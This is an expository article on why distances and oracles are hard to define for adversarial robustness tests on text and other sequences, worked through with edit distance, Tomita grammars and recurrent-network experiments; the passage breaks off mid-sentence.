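# Why distances and rules are hard to specify for robustness tests on text, speech and other sequences

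## What a robustness test has to specify

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or the name of the animal in a photograph. In a robustness test, an evaluator alters some inputs in ways that should make no difference and checks whether the classifier's answers stay the same. Interest in such tests grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers with excellent test scores gave wrong answers for pictures that people could not tell from correctly classified ones (recounted in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, meaning one that someone has deliberately changed so that the model errs, while the correct label stays the same.

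Before running a robustness test, the evaluator has to specify what "ought to make no difference" means. This requires an oracle, which gives the correct label of an input; a perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input that the test allows; and a success measure, which turns the individual outcomes into a number.

### The test as a formula

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines an oracle as a "decision process generating ground truth labels" for one task. For images, the oracle is often a group of human annotators. An oracle can also be a grammar or a computer program. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues write the oracle as a function $O$ that maps every possible input to either a label or a "garbage class".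 They need the garbage class because a program searching for failures can produce inputs that no person would recognise as anything.

With an oracle in hand, one could count every input on which model and oracle disagree as a failure. Tramèr and colleagues give this as the broadest definition and explain why researchers seldom work with it: somebody would have to consult the oracle about each candidate, and human labels are expensive. Researchers therefore start from an input $x$ whose label they know and look only at its neighbours. They pick a distance $d$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest distance from the original that the test allows. For a model $f$ that classifies $x$ correctly, the test is then a search:

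$$\text{find } x' \text{ with}\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon,\qquad O(x')=O(x),\qquad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example that meets all three conditions. In the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" reversed the label given by BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The change adds one letter, and any reader would give both sentences the same label.

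A distance with a budget is only one way to define a perturbation set. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) derives five kinds of allowed input from what real attackers need. Some attackers might need a change that nobody can detect. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally only has to preserve its content, since viewers will tolerate cropped edges. A recording meant to trick a voice assistant must not make people in the room suspicious, but need not resemble any particular original. A spammer can write anything that still carries the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case that required an undetectable change, which is the kind that a small distance budget comes closest to describing.

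Morris and colleagues use yes-or-no conditions to define which changes to a text are allowed. Depending on the purpose, a change must keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, leave most characters in place, or give a reader no sign that the text was altered.

The usual success measure for images is robust error, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong answer:

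$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the known label of $x$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the model's answer differs from $y$. Papers on text more often report the attack success rate, which covers only the inputs that the model originally classified correctly. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and a search finds changes that make it misclassify 270 of those, the attack success rate is 30%, while the robust error is 37% because it includes the 100 original mistakes.

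Both numbers depend on how well the evaluator searches for the worst allowed change. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators use approximate methods, and a model can look robust because the search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018, stronger attacks had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than claimed. The perturbation set matters at least as much, and an attack success rate is close to meaningless without it. Morris and colleagues kept the search process of TextFooler, a well-known attack on text classifiers, and tightened only the conditions on meaning and grammar. The attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

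### Why images made this look easy

The formula contains the oracle's verdict on $x'$, which is the expensive part. Image researchers found a way to do without it. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so the file discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no business changing its answer over differences smaller than that. They measured the change by its largest entry,

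$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty=\max_i |x_i-x'_i|,$$

and in their best-known demonstration allowed .007 per entry, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding. Nobody can see such a change. A human annotator would therefore give $x'$ the label of $x$, and the evaluator can copy the label over without asking anyone.

Pixel values also make the search fast. The network's arithmetic treats them as continuous, so a program can compute which direction to move each pixel to increase the model's error, then move them all at once by $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. The setting has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two pictures that look identical to the human eye and differ by a small norm, meaning that the total size of the pixel changes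 is small. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit this convenience with making image recognition the benchmark for much of the work on verifying networks.

The convenience has limits even for images. A larger budget needs a new argument that the changes leave the correct label the same. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of .25 for handwritten digits because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank and people read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of all attacked images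 no longer fitted their original label, which puts human accuracy near 90%, compared with 74% for their model. The human study was small, so the 10% is rough, but it means that some of what the benchmark counted as model error came from images whose labels were no longer correct.

The distance can also be too strict. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual pixel distances.

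### What is different about sequences

A sequence is an ordered list of symbols, such as a sentence, a program or a strand of DNA. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, names two difficulties that arise because the symbols are discrete. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or two sentences, and the gradient method does not work because no small step leads from one word towards another. Recorded speech is a partial exception because a waveform is a list of numbers that a tester can change slightly, much like pixel values.

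Discreteness also removes the argument that let image researchers skip the oracle. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by less than 1/255 of its range, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol, and a reader can see it. Morris and colleagues write that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable". That holds for text as readers see it, but a computer can store "é" as one code or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look the same on the page. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) says that the norm in the image formula captures the notion of an imperceptible change. For text, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says that imperceptibility can be hard to measure and limits a "proxy distance" instead. Anyone who uses such a proxy then has to show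 that it tracks something readers care about.

Sequences also vary in length, and a pixel-style distance, which compares entries position by position, is undefined for words of different lengths, such as "cat" and "cart". It also misleads for words of equal length. "Flaw" and "lawn" differ in all four positions, although dropping the "f" and adding an "n" turns the first into the second. A one-pixel shift causes the same problem in images, and in text every inserted letter causes it. Finally, order carries meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a measure that compares only vocabularies puts them at distance zero.

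### Edit distance

The standard answer to varying lengths is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of single symbols that turn one sequence into another. Trying out every series of edits would take far too long. The usual method fills in a table whose cell $D(i,j)$ holds the distance between the first $i$ symbols of one string $s$ and the first $j$ symbols of the other string $t$. The top row and the left column simply count up from zero, because turning an empty string into $j$ symbols takes $j$ insertions. Every other cell follows from three neighbours:

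$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete)}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert)}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[s_i\neq t_j] & \text{(match or substitute)}\end{cases}$$

The bracket is 0 if the two symbols agree and 1 if they differ. For "cat" and "cart" the table looks like this:

| | – | c | a | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
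| **t** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer, 1, is in the bottom right cell. It carries over unchanged from the cell diagonally above, since both words end in "t". That cell compares "ca" with "car" and holds a 1 for the inserted "r".

Edit distance is a metric, which means that it is never negative, is zero exactly when the two strings are identical, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality. Under the triangle inequality, the distance from $a$ to $c$ is at most the distance from $a$ to $b$ plus the distance from $b$ to $c$, so an evaluator who makes one edit and then another knows that the result lies within two edits of the start.

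The axioms place no condition on labels. Suppose the task is to decide whether a word names an animal. "Rat" and "cart" are both one edit away from "cat", so a budget of 1 allows both. Only the oracle's condition in the formula excludes "cart", because it does not name an animal.

### An exact oracle

For some sets of strings, people can write down an oracle that is never wrong. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and then accepts or rejects it. Take strings of 0s and 1s, and let the correct label be "accept" if the string contains no 0. Two states are enough:

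| State | reads 0 | reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (start, accepting) | go to B | stay in A |
| B (rejecting) | stay in B | stay in B |

On the string 1101 the machine stays in A for two symbols, moves to B at the 0 and remains there, so it rejects.

This is enough for a complete test. Let $x$ be 111, with edit distance and a budget of 1. Nine other strings lie within the budget: 011, 101 and 110 by substitution, 11 by deletion, and 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 by insertion. Of these, the DFA accepts only 11 and 1111, so only those two changes keep the label. A neural network that accepts 111 and rejects 1111 has clearly failed, because the DFA accepts both.

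However, a DFA can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula pair up, because it would need infinitely many states, one for each possible number of open brackets. It is far less able to serve as an exact oracle for the sentiment of a film review.

### The problem as Wang and colleagues stated it

Wang and colleagues wanted to verify recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. They wrote in 2018 that comprehensive distances for real-world sequential data are "very difficult, if not impossible" to design, and attributed this to the lack of a suitable oracle and a proper distance. In their example, from sentiment analysis, earlier researchers had fooled a recurrent network by changing a single word, but the altered sentence contained grammatical errors. The change was minimal by word count, but whether it was acceptable depends on grammar and meaning,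 and Wang and colleagues saw no practical way to write those constraints down.

They offered this as the motivation for their work and did not prove it. The missing oracle is the more serious gap. People can judge sentences, but a search may produce thousands of candidates for them to read. An evaluator cannot simply copy the original label over, as one does for images, because changing a single word can reverse it. A distance is available, since edit distance obeys the axioms and is quick to compute. (Wang and colleagues mistakenly call its computation NP-hard in their conclusion. The table for strings of $m$ and $n$ symbols has only $(m+1)(n+1)$ cells. The number of strings within the edit budget is what grows rapidly. Over a 26-letter alphabet, "cat" has 179 neighbours at one edit and more than 6,000 at two, counting insertions alone.) But edit distance does not guarantee that inputs to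 which the oracle gives the same label always lie nearer than inputs with a different one, a property that Tramèr and colleagues call alignment.

Wang and colleagues responded by narrowing the task. They used the oracle to set the budget, so a string can be changed by no more than its distance to the nearest string with a different label. Instead of natural language, they used strings from seven simple grammars, each with a DFA that labels every string correctly.

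## A case where everything can be specified: strings from simple grammars

Tomita devised the seven grammars in 1982 to test how well a hill-climbing program, which improves a candidate automaton in small steps, could recover the right automaton from examples (*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, 2025). Each grammar accepts some strings of 0s and 1s and rejects the rest. The two example strings in each row of the table are one edit apart.

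| Grammar | What it accepts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strings with no 0 | 1111 | 1101 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | strings in which no odd run of 0s comes directly after an odd run of 1s | 1001 | 1011 |
| 4 | strings that do not contain 000 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 5 | strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 1001 | 1011 |
| 6 | strings in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 1001 | 1011 |
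| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 1001 | 10101 |

None of the seven DFAs needs more than five states. The DFA for grammar 4 counts consecutive 0s, resets the count at every 1, and on the third 0 in a row moves to a rejecting state that it never leaves. It labels any string of 200 symbols correctly in 200 steps. Researchers still use the grammars for this reason. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), for example, draws test strings for new networks by simulating the same automata.

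### How far apart accepted and rejected strings lie

Wang and colleagues wanted a number for how close a grammar's accepted strings are to its rejected ones. Take all strings of length $N$, and let $A_N$ be the accepted and $R_N$ the rejected ones. For each accepted string, find the distance to the nearest rejected string, and average these distances. Then do the same starting from the rejected strings. The average edit distance is the mean of the two results:

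$$D^N=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{|A_N|}\sum_{a\in A_N}\min_{r\in R_N}d(a,r)\;+\;\frac{1}{|R_N|}\sum_{r\in R_N}\min_{a\in A_N}d(r,a)\right).$$

Grammar 1 is easy to check by hand. At length 8 it accepts only 11111111, and one substitution makes that string unacceptable, so the first average is 1. A rejected string needs one substitution for each 0. The 255 rejected strings contain 1,024 zeros in total, so the second average is 4.02 and the mean of the two averages is 2.51. The other values are as follows.

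| Grammar | Length 8 | Length 10 | Length 12 | Length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.75 |

The name is slightly misleading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the same values and explain that they compared only strings of equal length and counted only substitutions, a measure known as Hamming distance. This matters for grammar 2, whose only accepted string of length 8 is 10101010. The string 01010101 differs from it in all eight positions, but can be turned into it with two edits, by deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end. Grammar 2 would score lower than the table shows if insertions and deletions were also counted.

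An average over accepted and rejected strings also does not show which group is close to the border. Grammar 1 has the highest values in the table, but these come entirely from its rejected strings. Each of its accepted strings is one edit away from rejection.

Wang and colleagues say that the average grows without limit for grammars 1, 2 and 7, but only that it is greater than 1 for grammars 3 and 4. It grows without limit for those two as well, only more slowly. A random string of length $N$ has about $N/4$ runs of 0s. To make the string acceptable to grammar 4, every 000 must be broken up, which takes 2/7 of a substitution per run on average, or about $N/14$ in total. The growth is hard to see at length 14, but at length 200 a typical random string is about 14 edits away from the nearest string that grammar 4 accepts.

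### The neighbours of one string

For a robustness test with a budget of 1, the evaluator needs to know which single edits leave the label unchanged. The string 1001 is a convenient example because grammars 3 to 7 all accept it. It has 13 neighbours at edit distance 1.

| Edit | Results | Accepted by grammar 4 | Accepted by grammar 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0001, 1101, 1011, 1000 | 1101, 1011 | none |
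| Insertion | 01001, 11001, 10001, 10101, 10011, 10010 | all except 10001 | none |
| Deletion | 001, 101, 100 | all three | none |

Under grammar 4, two of the four substitutions keep the label and the other two change it by creating 000. With insertions and deletions included, 10 of the 13 edits keep the label. Grammar 3 accepts 7 of the same 13 strings and grammar 7 accepts 11.

No single edit to a string that grammar 5 accepts keeps its label. An insertion or deletion changes the number of 0s or the number of 1s by one, so that count becomes odd. A substitution takes one symbol from one count and adds it to the other, so both become odd. Some strings at distance 2, such as 1111, keep the label, but every string at distance 1 has the opposite label. The budget that Wang and colleagues chose ends at the nearest string with a different label, so it excludes the strings at distance 2.

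Grammar 6 behaves the same way, because a substitution changes the difference between the counts by 2 and an insertion or deletion changes it by 1, and neither is a multiple of 3. Any single edit also breaks the pattern of grammar 2. Under grammar 1, the rule in the earlier 111 example, only adding or removing a 1 keeps the label. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their test only on grammars 3, 4 and 7.

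### The test on strings of length 200

The experiments used five kinds of recurrent network. Each keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. An Elman network, the oldest and simplest kind, adds a weighted copy of the new symbol to a weighted copy of the old state and squashes the result into a fixed range. A second-order network multiplies the symbol and state instead, which resembles a DFA, where the next state depends on the current state and symbol together. MI-RNN, short for multiplicative integration, approximates the second-order network with fewer weights. LSTM and GRU networks have gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

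The networks had learned from short strings. In their comparative study, Wang and colleagues used at most 12 symbols for grammars 3 and 4 and at most 16 for grammar 7. For the robustness test they moved to strings of 200 symbols, because recurrent networks tend to lose track of what they read long ago. The procedure for each string was:

1. Draw a random string of length 200 that the network labels correctly according to the true DFA.
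2. Generate every string within one edit of it.
3. Run the DFA on each of these neighbours and skip those whose label has changed.
4. Run the network on the others. If it gives a wrong answer for any of them, count the original string as a failure and go on to the next.

The adversarial accuracy is the share of strings without a failure. Since the network labelled every original string correctly, this equals one minus the attack success rate. (The published algorithm divides the number of failures by the string length. That must be a misprint for the number of strings, because with 100 strings of length 200 the accuracy could never fall below 0.5, and one reported value does.) Each trial used 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings, and Wang and colleagues averaged over 30 trials.

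| Grammar | Original strings | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | accepted | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | accepted | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7 | rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

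The Elman network's adversarial accuracy on grammar 3 was only 0.04. For about 2,880 of the 3,000 accepted strings, at least one edit kept the string acceptable but made the network reject it. The network may still have been right about most of the neighbours. If a network erred independently on 1% of them and a string had 300 label-preserving neighbours, the chance of getting all 300 right would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Real errors on similar strings are not independent, but the calculation illustrates how a modest error rate can produce a very low adversarial accuracy when a single mistake counts as failure.

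The same network scored 1.00 on the rejected strings of grammar 3, probably because it tends to reject long strings. A network that rejected everything would also score 1.00 there without having learned any grammar, which is a good reason to report scores for accepted and rejected strings separately.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an Elman network cannot generalise to long strings, which seems true of the one they trained but doubtful as a general claim in light of later work. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained a five-layer version on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500. The best of 40 training runs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on six of seven regular languages (languages that a DFA can recognise). However, the seven do not include grammar 3, and they measured ordinary accuracy,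 not the worst case over all neighbours.

Wang and colleagues also expected grammars with a smaller average edit distance to be harder to learn robustly, but their results on three grammars don't support this. At length 14, grammar 4 has the smallest average of the three but produced no failures worth reporting, while grammar 7 has the largest and three networks failed on it. They attribute the failures on grammar 7 to unbalanced training data, since it accepts very few of the possible strings.

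### How much a score of 1.00 covers

This test is exact for each string it examines because it tries every neighbour, whereas the result for images depends on how good the search is. It covers only a sample of strings, though, since there are $2^{200}$ binary strings of length 200. Wang and colleagues found no failures for the second-order network or MI-RNN. With zero failures in 3,000 random draws, the true failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, for strings drawn in the same way.

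The perfect scores on rejected strings are weak evidence of robustness because the strings are drawn at random. A random string of length 200 contains 000 at about 25 positions, so no single edit can make grammar 4 accept it, and a network that detects any one of the 25 will reject all the neighbours. The LSTM's 0.96 on grammar 3 is worse than it looks for the same reason, since those strings typically break the rule in about 20 places.

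A harder test uses pairs of strings that are one edit apart and have opposite labels. For *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) built 1,800 regular languages with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 symbols and automata of up to 613 states. They trained four kinds of network on strings of 20 to 29 symbols and compared the networks' results on these adversarial pairs with their results on randomly drawn strings. Half the strings in every test set were accepted, so guessing would score 0.5.

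| Test strings | Random | Pairs at the border |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 symbols | 0.944 | 0.781 |
| 31 to 50 symbols | 0.888 | 0.734 |

Scores fell about 15 points when the test moved to the border, but only about 5 when it moved to longer strings. Someone who saw only the 0.944 might think the networks had learned the languages. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported networks with perfect training and test accuracy that misclassified other strings from the same simple languages.

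Wang and colleagues looked for sensitivity failures, in which the network changes its answer although the correct label stays the same. Border pairs instead reveal invariance failures, in which the network gives both strings the same answer although their correct labels differ. Grammars 2, 5 and 6 leave nothing to test for sensitivity at distance 1, but they are ideal for finding invariance failures because every edit of an accepted string produces a border pair.

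Butoi and colleagues tested repetitions of 01, a language closely related to grammar 2. They made half of their rejected strings by applying a few random edits to accepted ones, and checked each result against the grammar because a random edit can leave a string acceptable. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM both reached 1.00 on this language. The best transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reached 0.86. Its errors were concentrated on rejected strings one or two edits from an accepted one, although its training data contained many such strings.

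### What it costs to check every neighbour

Different edits can produce the same string, so counting edits would overcount the neighbours. For a string of $n$ symbols from an alphabet of $k$, substitutions give $n(k-1)$ distinct strings, $k-1$ for each position. Insertions give $n(k-1)+k$, since inserting a 0 before or after an existing 0 has the same result. Deletions give one string per run of equal symbols, because deleting any symbol in a run has the same result.

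A binary string of length 200 therefore has 200 neighbours by substitution, 202 by insertion and at most 200 by deletion. Deletion gives one distinct neighbour per run of identical symbols, and a random string has about 100 runs, so the total is around 500. The experiment needed roughly 3 million DFA checks for each network and grammar, at 200 steps each, which is little computation.

The formula gives very different numbers for text. If each word is treated as a symbol from a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-word sentence has 999,980 neighbours one substitution away. A person who took five seconds to judge each one would need 58 days without a break. With two substitutions the number rises to about 475 billion, compared with 19,900 for the binary string.

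The standard table method computes edit distance in time that grows with the square of the string length. *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Backurs and Indyk, 2014) gives evidence that no algorithm can do much better. An algorithm that ran in time $O(n^{2-\delta})$ for some constant $\delta>0$ would also solve satisfiability, a standard logic problem, faster than a widely used conjecture allows. Wang and colleagues cite this paper for calling edit distance NP-hard, a term for problems with no known algorithm that is always reasonably fast, but the paper does not show that. *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping* (2015) extends the argument for this quadratic limit to binary strings. By 2015, according to *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015), decades of work had improved on the square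 of the length only by a factor of about $\log^2 n$.

For two strings of length 200, the edit-distance table has 40,401 cells. The robustness test doesn't need this table, because it makes the edits itself and the distance is already known. The test takes a lot of computation because it has to visit many strings, and each additional edit allowed multiplies their number by roughly $nk$. The average edit distance also involves many strings, since it covers all $2^N$ strings of length $N$, which is 16,384 at length 14 and over a million at length 20.

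For a known grammar, it is sometimes possible to sample border pairs without listing them all. Van der Poel and colleagues combined three machines into one: an automaton for the accepted strings, another for the rejected strings, and a device that relates every string to its neighbours at distance 1. Each path through the combined machine gives one border pair, so they could draw pairs at random.

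### What the test relied on

Wang and colleagues could run their test because they knew the grammar and could write down its DFA. The alphabet had only two symbols, which kept the number of neighbours to a few hundred per string. The DFA could also be used to label millions of strings without error, so they didn't have to assume that a small change left the correct label the same.

Program code meets some of these conditions. Programming languages have exact grammars, although checking nested brackets takes more than a DFA. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) describes how to find every valid string within a given edit distance of a broken program by intersecting the set of nearby strings with the set the grammar allows. The method works on grammatical tokens instead of raw text to keep the alphabet manageable. But its oracle only decides whether a program is well formed. Replacing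 a plus sign with a minus sign is a single edit that keeps the syntax valid but changes what the program computes.

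## Why no fixed distance follows the correct label

A single edit can reverse the meaning of a film review, while a complete rewrite can leave it intact. The table shows edits to the review "the plot is good", counted in whole words.

| Changed review | Word edits | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| the plot is not good | 1 | negative |
| I enjoyed how the story unfolds | 6 | positive |

A budget of 1 allows only the negative review, and a budget of 6 allows both. No budget allows only the positive review, which is the one a robustness test should include. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this problem arises with any distance that does not match the oracle, and that building a distance that does match is as hard as the classification task.

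### Small budgets and large budgets

A distance $d$ is aligned with an oracle $O$ if inputs with the same label always lie nearer than the others: whenever $O(x_1)=O(x)$ and $O(x_2)\neq O(x)$,

$$d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2).$$

One counterexample is enough to make a distance misaligned. The table supplies one for word edit distance, since 6 is greater than 1.

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different valid label. For "the plot is good", this distance is 1. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, some input $x_1$ with the same label is at least as far from $x$ as the nearest input $x_2$ with a different label. Suppose a developer trains a model until it gives the same answer to every input within a budget $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

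If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the budget contains only label-preserving changes but leaves out $x_1$, so the model may still get $x_1$ wrong, which would be a sensitivity failure. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the budget includes $x_2$, and training requires the model to give $x_2$ the label of $x$, which is an invariance failure. For the film review, a budget of 0 tests no changes, and a budget of 1 rewards a model for calling "the plot is not good" positive.

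The argument applies to robust error, which assigns the original label to every input within the budget. It does not apply if an oracle checks each candidate and throws out those whose label has changed, as the DFA did in the test by Wang and colleagues. A misaligned distance therefore does little harm when used to generate candidates, but does harm when an evaluator uses it in place of the oracle.

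### An aligned distance would already solve the task

Could someone simply design a better distance? Tramèr and colleagues answer this in their Lemma 4. The core of the proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose $d$ is aligned, and collect one labelled example from each class. For film reviews, that means one positive and one negative review.
2. Take any new review $x$. It shares its label with one of the two examples and not with the other.
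3. Because $d$ is aligned, $x$ is nearer to the example whose label it shares.
4. Copying the label of the nearest example therefore gives the correct answer, whatever $x$ is.

With an aligned distance, the one-word reviews "wonderful" and "dreadful" would be enough to label every other review correctly, by giving each the label of the nearer example. Word edit distance cannot do this. If the two examples are "the plot is good" and "I was bored throughout", then "the plot is not good" is one edit from the positive example and five from the negative one, so the method wrongly labels it positive.

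The converse of the lemma also holds, because a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This is not quite a metric, because different reviews can be at distance 0. Changing the distance to 0 for identical inputs, 1 for different inputs with the same label, and 2 for inputs with different labels makes it a metric and keeps it aligned.

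Aligned distances can exist, but anyone who had one could use it as the oracle and would not need it as a substitute for one. They also have to be built for a particular task. Sorting reviews by sentiment requires "the plot is good" to be nearer to "the battery is good" than to "the plot is not good", while sorting by subject requires the reverse. No single distance can satisfy both, which rules out any distance fixed before the task is known, such as edit distance.

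### The measured case: handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured the damage on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which researchers had made networks robust to large budgets. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the largest budget in the experiment let every pixel change by up to 0.4. That is a large change, since a budget of 0.5 could turn every pixel of every image the same grey.

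To change a digit automatically, a program rotated, shifted and resized training images of a different digit, picked the one closest to the original, and moved the original's pixels towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

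| Budget | Automatic changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the networks they tested had a certificate, a proof that its answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance. The certificate guaranteed 87% accuracy on the test set at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time, but matched the label people now gave only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, and the correct answer had changed for many of these images.

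Among the automatic examples at a budget of 0.4 whose label had changed, a network with ordinary training and no defence agreed with people on 51%, while five networks built to resist small changes agreed on between 8% and 27%. These figures are rough because they rest on a few dozen images, but the undefended network also agreed with people more often at a budget of 0.3 and in an experiment that limited the number of changed pixels.

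A network can ignore the strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 5 and still do well on the MNIST test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how clean the data is. The digits are centred and straightened, so hardly any images fall halfway between two digits, and a network can classify them using features that have little to do with shape. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally.

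### A test can manage with less than alignment

A robustness test needs much less than alignment. An evaluator can choose a budget so small that no change within it alters the correct label, and then every changed answer is a real error. A model must pass such a test to be robust, but passing is not enough, because the model may still go wrong on label-preserving changes outside the budget.

This reply works fairly well for images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images with different labels come to each other, using the largest change to any pixel as the distance. It used datasets including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's classes).

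| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

(They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.) They also proved that if different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust up to a budget of $r$. An image moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $2r-r=r$ from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

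This classifier resembles the one in Lemma 4, but it requires every member of every class, whereas a classifier using an aligned distance requires only one example of each. Separation is therefore a much weaker property than alignment, and a dataset can be separated without being aligned. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes image classes that are well separated even though some images are closer to a member of another class than to members of their own.

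The distances in the table are only between images in the datasets, so they can overstate how large a budget is safe. For MNIST, half the distance of 0.737 is about 0.37, so by the theorem an accurate and robust classifier exists at a budget of 0.3. Yet people gave a different label to 21% to 26% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that budget. The altered digits lie between the classes, where the dataset has no images. A budget of 0.1 leaves much more room for error.

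Tramèr and colleagues also found that training a network to resist even changes below 0.1 made it worse than an undefended network on their label-changing examples. This is a good reason not to treat robustness to such small changes as the whole goal of training. It does not invalidate the test, because a network that changes its answer over an invisible difference is still wrong.

### Why the reply is weaker for text

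If an evaluator suspects that an image budget is large enough to change the correct label, they can keep shrinking it. A budget for sequences can't go below one edit, and even one edit may change the correct label. Grammar 5 is the extreme case, since any single edit to a string it accepts changes the label.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, offer a way to say how close a given text comes to this extreme. They start from a count that mathematicians use for strings of two symbols. Let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the string $x$ with its $i$-th symbol flipped, and let $f$ give the label. The sensitivity at $x$ is the number of positions where a flip changes the label:

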